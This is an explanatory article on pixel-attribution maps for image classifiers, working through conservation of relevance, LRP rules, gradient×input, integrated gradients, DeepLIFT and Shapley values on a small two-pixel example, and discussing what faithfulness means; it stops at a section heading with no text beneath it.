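# Conservation of relevance and the faithfulness of pixel-attribution maps

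## Attribution maps and the question they are meant to answer

A pixel-attribution map gives each pixel of an image a score that represents the pixel's contribution to a particular output of an image classifier. Researchers also call it a saliency map or a heatmap, since software usually draws it in colour. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes a convention in which red marks features that raise the output and blue marks features that suppress it.

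Attribution maps exist because today's image classifiers are deep neural networks, which compute their outputs through long chains of arithmetic on a great many learned numbers. Nobody can read those numbers and see why a network labeled a particular photograph "ship", but a person can take in a map at a glance. Many methods also make the map's scores add up to the network's output, a property called conservation of relevance. This is appealing because the map then looks like a full account of where the output came from. Whether such a map is faithful, meaning that it agrees with what the network does, is a separate and disputed question.

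### From pixels to logits

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. Each pixel of an ordinary 8-bit greyscale image holds a value from 0 for black to 255 for white (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). Each pixel of a colour image holds three values, for red, green and blue, so when a classifier is given a colour image 100 pixels high and 100 wide, its only input is a list of 30,000 numbers.

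It processes the list in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and adds a bias, a number that does not depend on the image. Most neurons then apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Training sets the weights and biases. The textbook example in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) subtracts the bias, which is equivalent to adding a negative one. The bias then acts as a threshold, and a neuron whose weighted sum is below it outputs zero. A neuron with a weighted sum of 3.596 and a bias of 5 outputs ReLU(3.596 − 5) = 0, while one with a sum of 19.486 and a bias of 9 outputs 19.486 − 9 = 10.486.

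Each layer takes the outputs of the previous layer as its inputs. Convolutional layers, which slide one small set of weights across the whole image, also compute weighted sums. The final layer usually leaves out the ReLU and produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities sum to 1 (*Deep Learning Activation Functions*, 2024).

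Attribution methods mostly explain a class's logit rather than its probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) noted the reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they generated artificial images to score highly for a given class. A class's probability, unlike its logit, can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, so an image with a high probability of "goose" may contain little that the network treats as goose.

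### The linear case, where the answer is obvious

Suppose a classifier had a single layer, with no ReLU and no bias. Its logit would be

f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn

and there would be little to argue about. Pixel i puts the term wi·xi into the sum, so its score should be wi·xi. The scores add up to the logit exactly, and setting a pixel to zero lowers the logit by exactly that pixel's score, whatever the other pixels are doing. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, note that many scientific fields have preferred linear models for the insight they give, even at a cost in accuracy. (With a bias b, the products miss the logit by b, and someone has to decide which pixels, if any, should carry it.)

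The gradient of f is the list of its partial derivatives. Each one is the rate at which f changes when one pixel changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For a linear model, the derivative with respect to pixel i is wi at every image. Weight times input is therefore the same as gradient×input, which multiplies each pixel's value by the derivative of the logit with respect to that pixel and can also be applied to nonlinear networks.

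Whether to multiply the gradient by the input depends on what one wants to know. Ancona and colleagues give the example of two investments, x1 and x2, that grow into a final capital of 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar needs the gradient, (1.05, 10), which favours x2. An investor who put $100,000 into x1 and $1,000 into x2, and wants to know where the resulting $115,000 came from, needs the products of gradient and input. These are $105,000 for x1 and $10,000 for x2, so most of the total came from x1. An attribution map whose scores sum to the output is likewise meant to show how much of the total came from each input.

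A formal result also supports the word "obvious". *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) starts from a few requirements. Among them, the scores must sum to the change in output from some baseline (a reference input, such as a black image, that represents the absence of features), and the scores for a sum of two models must be the sums of their scores. The requirements leave gradient×input as the only candidate for a linear model, and gradient×input plus a remainder for a smooth nonlinear one.

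### Why a deep network is different

The trouble comes from the ReLUs. A neuron whose weighted sum is positive passes it on, and a neuron whose sum is negative passes on zero, so the weights that connect a pixel to the logit depend on which neurons are on, and that depends on all the pixels together. As long as no neuron switches, the network behaves like a linear model, apart from a constant that the biases contribute. If the image changes enough to switch some neurons, the network behaves like a different linear model. In Lapuschkin and colleagues' example of a network that detects ships, no single list of weights could serve for every photograph, because the best evidence is the wheelhouse in some and the sails or the bow in others.

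Simonyan and colleagues dealt with this by approximating the function near one image. They used a first-order Taylor expansion, the linear function that matches the logit's value and slope at that image, and its weights are the gradient there. Computing the gradient takes little compute. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, starts from the logit and works back through the layers, multiplying by the weights of each in turn and setting to zero whatever arrives at a neuron that was off. For their map, they took the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, and for colour images the largest of the three channels. The approximation is good close to the image, but a black image, or the same photograph with the ship painted out, is usually not close.

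A network with two pixels is enough to show what can happen:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

f = h1 − h2

Let the input be x1 = 2 and x2 = 1. Then h1 = 3, h2 = 1, and the logit f is 2. Both neurons are on, so both contribute to the gradient. The route through h1 contributes (1, 1), and the route through h2 contributes (−1, 1), because f subtracts h2 and h2 subtracts x2. The gradient is therefore (0, 2). Multiplying it by the pixel values gives a gradient×input of (0·2, 2·1) = (0, 2). The scores sum to the logit, and x2 receives the entire attribution.

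Algebra supports this. As long as x1 exceeds x2 and both are positive,

f = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2

and x1 has cancelled out. Raise x1 from 2 to 5 and f remains 2.

Still, x1 plays a part in the output. It feeds both neurons, and the formula 2·x2 holds only because x1 is the larger pixel. If the two values are exchanged, so that x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, h2 switches off. Then f = x1 + x2 = 3, the gradient is (1, 1), and gradient×input gives (1, 2). If x1 is instead set to zero in the original input, f drops from 2 to 1. So a score of 0 for x1 is correct if the score describes small changes to x1, but it looks wrong if the score describes what would happen without x1. Knowing every weight in the network does not settle which of these a "contribution" ought to be.

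### Four families of method

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to produce a map, and most fall into four families, which *Playing the network backward* (2026) also uses to group the methods it compares. Gradient methods use the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel, either unchanged, multiplied by the pixel, or averaged over several altered versions of the image. Modified backpropagation methods also work backwards from the logit layer by layer, but they replace the gradient with their own score and use a rule to divide it among the neurons below. The best-known example is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015). Class activation maps take the coarse grids of neuron outputs in a late convolutional layer, weight each grid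 by its importance for the class, and stretch the weighted sum over the image. Perturbation methods alter parts of the image, for instance by covering them with a grey patch, and score each part by how much the output changes.

Perturbation methods are the easiest to interpret, since each score is a measured change in the output. They are also slow, and their results depend on choices that are hard to justify. Ancona and colleagues mention hours for a single image in some cases, whereas backpropagation needs one forward and one backward pass. In Ancona and colleagues' example, the map centred on the main subject of the photograph only when the grey patches were large. On the two-pixel network, replacing one pixel at a time with zero gives scores of 1 for x1 and 2 for x2, where gradient×input gave 0 and 2. The perturbation scores sum to 3, which is more than the total to be explained.

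This sort of disagreement is normal. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the methods put the features in the same order.) Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that which map one considers correct depends mostly on which assumptions one prefers. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient×input, one-at-a-time occlusion and the three other methods they analysed give identical scores on a linear model. These methods differ only on nonlinear models, where intuition from the linear case no longer applies.

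### What people use the maps for

People mostly use attribution maps to find out whether a classifier gets the right answer for a bad reason. For example, a classifier can score well on test images by relying on the background if the background correlates with the label in both the training and test images.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the perturbation method LIME, describes a classifier that researchers deliberately trained to have this flaw. They taught it to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and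 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. After the students had also seen explanations of the same predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The shift is large, though some of it may come from taking a second look, since the same students answered both times.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to a classifier trained on a standard collection of photographs and found a flaw that nobody had planted. The classifier was an older kind of model, not a deep network. For some horse pictures, LRP assigned the relevance to a small tag in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the researchers cut the tag out, the evidence for "horse" weakened considerably, and when they pasted one onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

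DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) described a similar case in medicine in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, following the recipe of several published systems, and found that the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The networks' attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the image edges and the laterality markers, the small labels that show which side of the body is which. The style of these markers differed between the sources of positive and negative images. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 changed accordingly, by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

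In both investigations, the map raised a suspicion that an experiment on the image then confirmed. That is a good way to use a map, and it does not require the map to be right every time. The map has to be much more reliable when it goes straight to someone who has to make a decision. A radiographer with a queue of patients is not going to edit each X-ray to check whether the highlighted pixels matter. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, gave student and qualified radiographers heatmaps, along with the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence, while they read skeletal X-rays. The feedback improved accuracy, except when the AI was wrong or when students read X-rays that showed pathology.

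A reader in that position would benefit greatly from a guarantee that came with the map. The one most often offered is conservation, which means that the scores add up to the output. Bach and colleagues built LRP around conservation, but they warned in the same paper that a decomposition with the right total is not unique and need not be meaningful. The question is therefore whether scores that add up to the output also explain it.

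## Conservation of relevance and the rules that enforce it

A gradient describes how the logit would change if the pixels changed. Bach and colleagues wanted to explain the logit's actual value, such as why it was 12 rather than zero. They took zero as the point of greatest uncertainty, where the output is evidence neither for nor against the class, and wanted each pixel's score to measure how far that pixel had moved the output from zero. They argued that the gradient could not provide such a score because a function's slope at a point has no direct relationship to its value there.

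Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, compared a gradient-based map with an LRP map on a photograph of a scooter. The gradient-based map gave high scores to areas of empty street. This makes sense for a gradient, since painting something like a motorbike there would raise the "scooter" score, but the empty street is not why the score was already high. The LRP map marked only scooter-like structures.

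### Conservation at the pixels and at every layer

At the pixels, conservation is a single equation. If R_i is the relevance of pixel i, then

f(x) = R_1 + R_2 + … + R_n

A positive R_i marks evidence for the class and a negative R_i marks evidence against it. Bach and colleagues also gave every neuron in the network a relevance, and they required the total to be the same at each layer on the way down:

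f(x) = … = Σ_k R_k (layer l+1) = Σ_j R_j (layer l) = … = Σ_i R_i (pixels)

The rules enforce conservation neuron by neuron. Each neuron k divides its relevance R_k into messages, one for each neuron j that feeds into it. The messages that leave k must sum to R_k, and the relevance of j is the sum of the messages it receives. If every neuron conserves relevance, so does every layer, and the total at the pixels equals the logit.

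Conservation lets a reader treat the scores in a map as parts of a fixed total. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, a book chapter on LRP, Samek, Arras and colleagues list conservation among the measurable aspects of faithfulness, because the summed scores then represent the total evidence at the output. They also ask that a score depend on both the pixel's value and how the model uses it, and that its sign be meaningful.

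Bach and colleagues used a counterexample to show that a conserving map need not be unique or meaningful. In it, a linear classifier has two inputs that contribute 5 and −3, so its output is 2. The sensible scores are 5 and −3, but dividing the output in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions gives 2·5/8 = 1.25 and 2·3/8 = 0.75, which also sum to 2. The second input, which counted against the class, now appears as evidence for it. Under this scheme every input's score has the same sign as the output, which Bach and colleagues considered unrealistic for many classification problems.

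They therefore presented LRP as a set of constraints that many different algorithms could satisfy. They suggested adding further constraints, such as requiring that an input with a larger positive contribution to a neuron receive at least as much of that neuron's relevance as an input with a smaller one. Many algorithms would still satisfy the constraints after such additions.

### The rules

Let a_j be the output of neuron j, or the value of pixel j, and let w_jk be the weight that connects it to neuron k. Then j contributes z_jk = a_j·w_jk to the weighted sum at k. Call the whole sum z_k, including the bias, which one can treat as the contribution of an extra input fixed at 1. Write z_jk⁺ for the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and z_k⁺ for the sum of all the positive contributions to k; z_jk⁻ and z_k⁻ do the same for negative ones. Every rule in the table has the form

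R_j = Σ_k (j's share at k) · R_k

and leaves relevance unchanged as it crosses a ReLU. The rules differ in the share. The last column gives the map for the two-pixel network with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and f = h1 − h2, at x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, where the logit is 2.

| Rule | Share of k's relevance that goes to j | Scores for (x1, x2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LRP-0 | z_jk / z_k | (0, 2) |
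| LRP-ε | z_jk / (z_k + ε·sign(z_k)) | (0.33, 0.83) with ε = 1 |
| LRP-αβ | α·z_jk⁺/z_k⁺ − β·z_jk⁻/z_k⁻, with α − β = 1 | (−1.33, 3.33) with α = 2, β = 1 |
| z+ rule | z_jk⁺ / z_k⁺ | (1.33, 0.67) |
| LRP-γ | (z_jk + γ·z_jk⁺) / (z_k + γ·z_k⁺) | (1.07, 0.93) with γ = 1 |

(The formula for LRP-γ assumes that a layer's inputs are not negative, which is true of ReLU outputs and of raw pixel values.)

LRP-0 divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The logit of 2 consists of 3 from h1 and −1 from h2, so h1 receives a relevance of 3 and h2 receives −1. At h1, the pixels contributed 2 and 1 to a sum of 3, so x1 gets 2 and x2 gets 1. At h2, they contributed 2 and −1 to a sum of 1, so x1 gets 2 × (−1) = −2 and x2 gets (−1) × (−1) = 1. The totals are 2 − 2 = 0 for x1 and 1 + 1 = 2 for x2.

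The z+ rule divides relevance among positive contributions only. Since h2 contributes negatively to the logit, it gets no relevance, and h1 gets all 2 units. x1 and x2 contribute to h1 in the ratio 2 to 1, so x1 gets 4/3 and x2 gets 2/3. Both maps conserve relevance at every layer and sum to 2, but LRP-0 gives all the relevance to x2, while the z+ rule gives x1 twice as much as x2. Because the z+ rule ignores h2's negative contribution, its map doesn't reflect the cancellation that reduces the logit to 2·x2.

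LRP-γ is the same as LRP-0 when γ = 0 and approaches the z+ rule as γ grows. At γ = 1, the two pixels receive nearly equal relevance on this network, so a modest change in γ can change which one ranks higher.

The other rules address a numerical problem. When a neuron's positive and negative contributions almost cancel, z_k is close to zero and the shares under LRP-0 have no upper limit. Contributions of 5 and −4.99, for example, give shares of 500 and −499. LRP-ε limits the shares by adding a small constant to the denominator, but some relevance is lost. With ε = 1 in the table, which is far larger than a network this small needs, the scores sum to only 1.17. As ε becomes very large, the remaining relevance approaches zero.

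LRP-αβ keeps positive and negative contributions in separate fractions, so they cannot cancel in a denominator. Bach and colleagues wrote its condition as α + β = 1, with a plus sign between the two fractions; later papers changed the sign of β. The z+ rule is the case α = 1, β = 0. With other settings, the second fraction is undefined for neurons such as h1 that have no negative contributions, so the rule needs an exception. For the scores in the table, h1 passes on its relevance in proportion to its contributions. If the software sets the undefined fraction to zero instead, h1 passes on twice the relevance it received, and the pixel scores sum to 6.

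People have chosen between these rules partly by theory and partly by how the maps look. In their 2016 paper, Samek and Montavon recommend α = 2 and β = 1 because this gives "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps", but a map's appearance is weak evidence that it is faithful. In their chapter, Samek and colleagues advise using several rules in one network. They would use LRP-0 only in the topmost layers, since its maps become noisy in deep networks, LRP-ε in the fully connected layers near the output, and LRP-γ or LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers. They favour positive contributions in the convolutional layers because the separate positive and negative effects of single pixels are hard to identify through many stacked layers, so it is easier to credit a group of neighbouring pixels together. They also point to deep Taylor decomposition, a theory that derives most of the rules from approximations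 at each neuron.

### Why LRP-0 is the same as gradient×input

LRP-0 contains no derivatives, and Bach and colleagues stressed that LRP does not need them. But Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) proved in *Not Just A Black Box* that LRP-0 gives exactly the same map as gradient×input in a network of ReLUs. They wrote out the rule for two successive layers and observed that the middle neuron's output cancels because it appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. Repeating this through the whole network leaves only the pixel values and the weights. Hobson (2022) reached the same conclusion in the blog series *Neural Networks, More than you wanted to Show*, using a change of variable that is easier to follow.

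Take a network without biases, and let m_j = R_j/a_j be the relevance of neuron j per unit of its output. LRP-0 gives

R_j = Σ_k (a_j·w_jk / z_k) · R_k

Divide both sides by a_j:

m_j = Σ_k w_jk · (R_k / z_k)

If neuron k is on, its output a_k equals its weighted sum z_k, so R_k/z_k is just m_k. If it is off, it contributed nothing to the layer above and received no relevance from it, so its term is zero. That leaves

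m_j = Σ w_jk · m_k, summed over the neurons k that are on

This is how backpropagation computes the gradient: multiply by the weights, and drop whatever arrives at a neuron that was off. The starting values also agree. LRP sets the relevance of the output equal to the logit, so m at the output is f/f = 1, and the derivative of the logit with respect to itself is 1. Two calculations that start from the same number and follow the same steps must arrive at the same result, so at the pixels m_i = ∂f/∂x_i and

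R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

The division is undefined where a_j is zero, but both methods then give a score of zero. On the two-pixel network, m is 3/3 = 1 at h1 and −1/1 = −1 at h2. Pixel x1 has a weight of 1 to both h1 and h2, so its m is 1 − 1 = 0. Pixel x2 has a weight of 1 to h1 and −1 to h2, so its m is 1 + 1 = 2. The values 0 and 2 are the two entries of the gradient.

Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring outputs, do not change the result, because LRP and the gradient both pass everything to the largest output. Activation functions other than the ReLU do change it. Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP-ε in general replaces the derivative of the activation function with the ratio of its output to its input, and the two are equal for a ReLU. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function, outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, so the ratio can become very large near zero, and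 they found that the maps became meaningless.

The equivalence also explains why LRP-0 conserves relevance. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every pixel doubles every weighted sum and the logit, without switching any neuron on or off. A function that scales this way equals the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by its gradient, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* states for these networks. Gradient×input therefore conserves relevance by itself, and LRP-0's layer-by-layer redistribution adds nothing to it.

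LRP-0 therefore shares the weaknesses of gradient×input. A pixel with the value zero always scores zero, even if the network depends heavily on it being dark. If black is zero, the strokes of a black letter on white paper cannot receive any relevance. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) criticizes LRP-ε for this and calls it "an obvious sign of bias". The usual remedy is a separate rule for the first layer. For pixels that range from l to h, the zᴮ rule replaces the contribution x_i·w_ij with x_i·w_ij − l·w_ij⁺ − h·w_ij⁻, where w_ij⁺ and w_ij⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the weight. A black pixel with a negative weight then receives relevance for not being white.

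### What to do with the biases

Real networks have biases, and a bias adds to a neuron's weighted sum without belonging to any pixel. Suppose two inputs contribute 0.1 and −0.09 to a neuron with a bias of 10. The sum is 10.01, and let the neuron's relevance be 10.01 as well. Nearly all of it is due to the bias. A rule that forces all the relevance onto the two inputs, in proportion to their contributions, has to divide by 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01:

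(0.1 / 0.01) · 10.01 = 100.1

(−0.09 / 0.01) · 10.01 = −90.09

The scores sum to 10.01, as conservation requires, but they are about a thousand times larger than the contributions they are supposed to describe. Hobson identified this as the real source of LRP's numerical trouble. When a neuron's output is large mostly because of its bias, the method scales up negligible inputs so that their scores sum to the full output.

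Whether LRP does this depends on the version of the formula. Bach and colleagues included the bias b_k in the denominator z_k, so the inputs together receive R_k·(1 − b_k/z_k). Here the inputs receive 0.01, and the bias absorbs the other 10. They added that one could return the missing relevance to the inputs if necessary. Sharing it equally would give 5.1 and 4.91, which restores the total but makes the negative input look helpful. Other descriptions of LRP leave the bias out of the formula, and Shrikumar and Greenside's proof had to assume that the formula included it.

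The ε term makes the scores smaller without making them much more informative. If the denominator leaves out the bias, the scores are 9.1 and −8.19 with ε = 0.1, and 0.99 and −0.89 with ε = 1. They sum to 0.91 and 0.10 respectively, far from the neuron's relevance of 10.01. The size of the scores depends on ε, a constant chosen to keep the arithmetic stable.

A more honest option is to give the bias its own relevance. Hobson proposed adding a list of ones to the network's input, one for each bias. Each 1 passes through the network unchanged until it reaches the neuron where it is needed, and there the bias acts as its weight. The network now has no biases in the formal sense, the proof above applies, and the scores in the example are 0.1, −0.09 and 10. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) similarly treats the bias as an extra neuron with an output of 1, and derives exact conservation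 among the ordinary neurons only for layers without biases. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) gives the corresponding formula for the whole network:

f(x) = Σ_i x_i·∂f/∂x_i + Σ_b b·∂f/∂b

where the second sum runs over all the biases. This is an exact account of the logit, but only the first sum belongs to the pixels, and nothing prevents the second from being larger. The method's answer is to combine the bias terms of the intermediate layers with the pixel scores in a single map.

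Scoring the bias separately can also make a map change abruptly. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.9 the neuron outputs zero, and both the input and the bias score zero. At x = 10.1 the output is only 0.1, but gradient×input gives the input a score of 10.1 and the bias a score of −10. A change of 0.2 in the input has produced two large scores that almost cancel, and someone who sees only the pixel scores will think that the input matters a great deal.

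Comparing the input with a baseline avoids this. The baseline is a reference input run through the same network, and the scores account for the difference between the two outputs. The bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels when the weighted sums are subtracted. With a baseline of zero, the neuron in the first example outputs 10 for the baseline and 10.01 for the image, and the scores 0.1 and −0.09 add up to the difference. For ReLU(x − 10), the input's score is 0 at x = 9.9 and 0.1 at x = 10.1. However, the scores in the first example now account for a difference of 0.01 instead of an output of 10.01, and the result depends on the choice of baseline.

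### Completeness, summation-to-delta and efficiency

Several methods outside LRP start from such a comparison, and each came with its own name for the requirement that the scores add up. For an input x and a baseline x′, it is

Σ_i R_i = f(x) − f(x′)

Ancona and colleagues point out that "completeness", "summation-to-delta" and "efficiency" all refer to this equation. Completeness is the same as conservation at the pixels if the baseline's logit is zero, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) includes a near-zero score in its definition of a baseline. Unlike conservation, completeness does not constrain the layers between the pixels and the output.

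The word "completeness" belongs to integrated gradients, a method introduced by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It fades the image in from the baseline along a straight line, averages each pixel's derivative along the way, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t·(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total rise. Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

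Averaging gradients along the path helps when a function has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues use f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient×input assigns x a score of zero, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. The slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so integrated gradients assigns x a score of 2·0.5 = 1, which equals the change in output. Averaging makes no difference on the two-pixel network with a black baseline. Both neurons stay on along the path (2t, t), so the gradient is (0, 2) throughout and the scores are again (0, 2).

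Sundararajan and colleagues called completeness a sanity check that the accounting is comprehensive, most useful when people use the model's score as a number, for example to set insurance premiums. Every path from the baseline to the image gives complete scores, so they defended the straight path by its simplicity and its equal treatment of inputs that play identical roles. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that two later papers gave counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove corrected versions that combine completeness with other requirements, such as linearity.

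"Summation-to-delta" is the term used for DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues developed in their 2016 and 2017 papers. It works backwards through the network, as LRP does, but it passes down differences from the baseline. If Δt is the change in an output t and C_i is the part of it that the method assigns to the change in input i, the requirement is

Σ_i C_i = Δt

For a weighted sum, C_i is the weight times the change in the input. For an activation function with input z and output y, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule replaces the derivative with the ratio Δy/Δz. These ratios multiply through the layers as derivatives do. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) rewrites the equation as a sum that starts from the baseline's output and adds one term per input. On the two-pixel network, the baseline sets every neuron to zero, both ratios are 1, and the map is again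 (0, 2). Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT with a zero baseline agrees with LRP-ε when the network has no biases and its activation functions map zero to zero.

The user chooses the baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues advised asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they used black, which is the background color. For DNA sequences they used either the expected frequencies of the four bases or shuffled copies of each sequence.

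A separate objection to LRP and DeepLIFT, from Sundararajan and colleagues, is that both can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. The two-pixel network shows this for the z+ rule. If its neurons are replaced with g1 = ReLU(2·x2) and g2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), and f = g1 − g2, the new network has the same logit as the old one for every pair of non-negative pixel values. At (2, 1), g1 is 2 and g2 is 0, so the z+ rule assigns all the relevance to x2 through g1. The map is (0, 2), whereas the original network's map is (4/3, 2/3). This difference may be useful to someone who wants to know how a network is wired, but no experiment on images could distinguish the two networks.

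"Efficiency" comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint cost among the players who incurred it. Let v(S) be the logit when the pixels in the set S have their values from the image and all the others have their baseline values. The Shapley value of pixel i, out of n pixels, is

s_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

where S runs over all sets of pixels that leave out i, and |S| is the number of pixels in S. This is the average effect of switching pixel i on, over all the orders in which one could switch the pixels on. The effects in any one order add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the averages do too.

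Two pixels can be added in only two orders. A black image has a logit of 0, x1 alone gives 2 − 2 = 0, x2 alone gives 1, and both together give 2. If x1 comes first, it adds 0 and x2 adds 2. If x2 comes first, it adds 1 and x1 adds 1. The averages are 0.5 for x1 and 1.5 for x2.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy completeness with the same baseline, but they assign different relevance to x1. For non-negative pixels, the network's logit equals x2 + min(x1, x2). Both methods attribute the first term to x2. Integrated gradients assigns the minimum entirely to the smaller pixel, because the minimum has a nonzero gradient only with respect to that pixel along the path, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the minimum function and admit that preferring one answer over the other "seems somewhat subjective". They also raise practical objections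 to using Shapley values for images. A 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000! pixel orders, and the calculation requires images with only some pixels switched on, some of which may look very different from the training images.

One can try to avoid such images by changing the definition of an absent feature, but this can cause worse problems. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, examine a version that replaces v(S) with the model's average output over the training examples that match the input on the features in S. They tested it on a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten measurements. The model, fitted to three-quarters of a set of 442 patients' records, gave seven of the measurements a weight of zero. All seven still received non-zero scores, because measurements with zero weight can carry information about those the model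 uses. Both versions satisfy efficiency, but the version with a baseline gave all seven a score of zero.

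## What faithfulness means when no correct map is known

The diabetes model ignored seven of its ten measurements, yet one version of the Shapley value gave all seven nonzero scores. These scores are wrong if they should describe the model, because changing any of the seven would not change its prediction, but they may be right if they should describe which measurements carry information about the disease. The word "faithful" is ambiguous in the same way, because a map can agree with one fact about a network and contradict another.

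### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that papers on explanation often conflate. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the prediction. They wrote about language-processing systems, but the distinction also applies to images. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, describe plausibility scores that count how many of a map's important pixels fall inside a region a person has drawn around the object. A map that outlined the horse would score higher than one that highlighted the source tag, even if the classifier recognised horses by the tag.

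Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning.

They also argue that an explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. A system could highlight random content words in a text when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output. By this argument, the radiographers' more accurate X-ray readings with AI feedback are evidence that the feedback was useful, but not that the heatmaps were faithful.

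The definition of faithfulness still relies on the phrase "reasoning process", which has no agreed meaning for a network. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers' tests rest on three assumptions, which they set out without endorsing:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar.
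- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of one another.

The two-pixel network, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and f = h1 − h2, shows problems with the last two. At (1.01, 1) the logit is 2 and gradient×input gives (0, 2). At (0.99, 1) the logit is 1.99, but h2 has switched off and the map is (0.99, 1). The inputs and outputs are almost identical but the maps are very different, so gradient×input fails the test of similar inputs, even though it uses the correct slopes at both points. The pixels' contributions aren't independent either. At (2, 1), removing x1 lowers the logit by 1, but if x2 is already zero, removing x1 changes nothing.

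### Function, computation and data

A map could be faithful to the network's function, to its computation, or to the data. A map of the function describes the logit that the network outputs for each possible image. A map of the computation describes the internal steps that produced the logit. A map of the data describes which pixels carry information about the label.

Even a question about the function can have more than one sound answer. At (2, 1), the effects of x1 and x2 are 0 and 2 when measured by small changes, and 1 and 2 when measured by removal. Both answers rank x2 above x1. The z+ rule's map, (1.33, 0.67), contradicts both by ranking x1 above x2.

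The z+ map describes only part of the computation. A full description needs four numbers, one for each route from a pixel through h1 or h2, and a map has only two. LRP-0 adds up each pixel's routes, so x1's +2 and −2 cancel and x1 appears to contribute nothing. The z+ rule leaves out h2. Its map correctly shows that x1 supplied two thirds of the sum at h1, but that is its share of one neuron's input, not of the logit.

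The weights alone do not determine how informative a pixel is about the logit, because that also depends on the data. Consider the same network, with logit f = 2·x2, on two datasets. In the first, x1 is exactly twice x2 in every image, so f = x1 and either pixel alone determines the logit. The two pixels are therefore equally informative. In the second, x2 varies between 0 and 1 while x1 varies independently between 1 and 2, so x1 carries no information about the logit.

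### An input that only cancels noise

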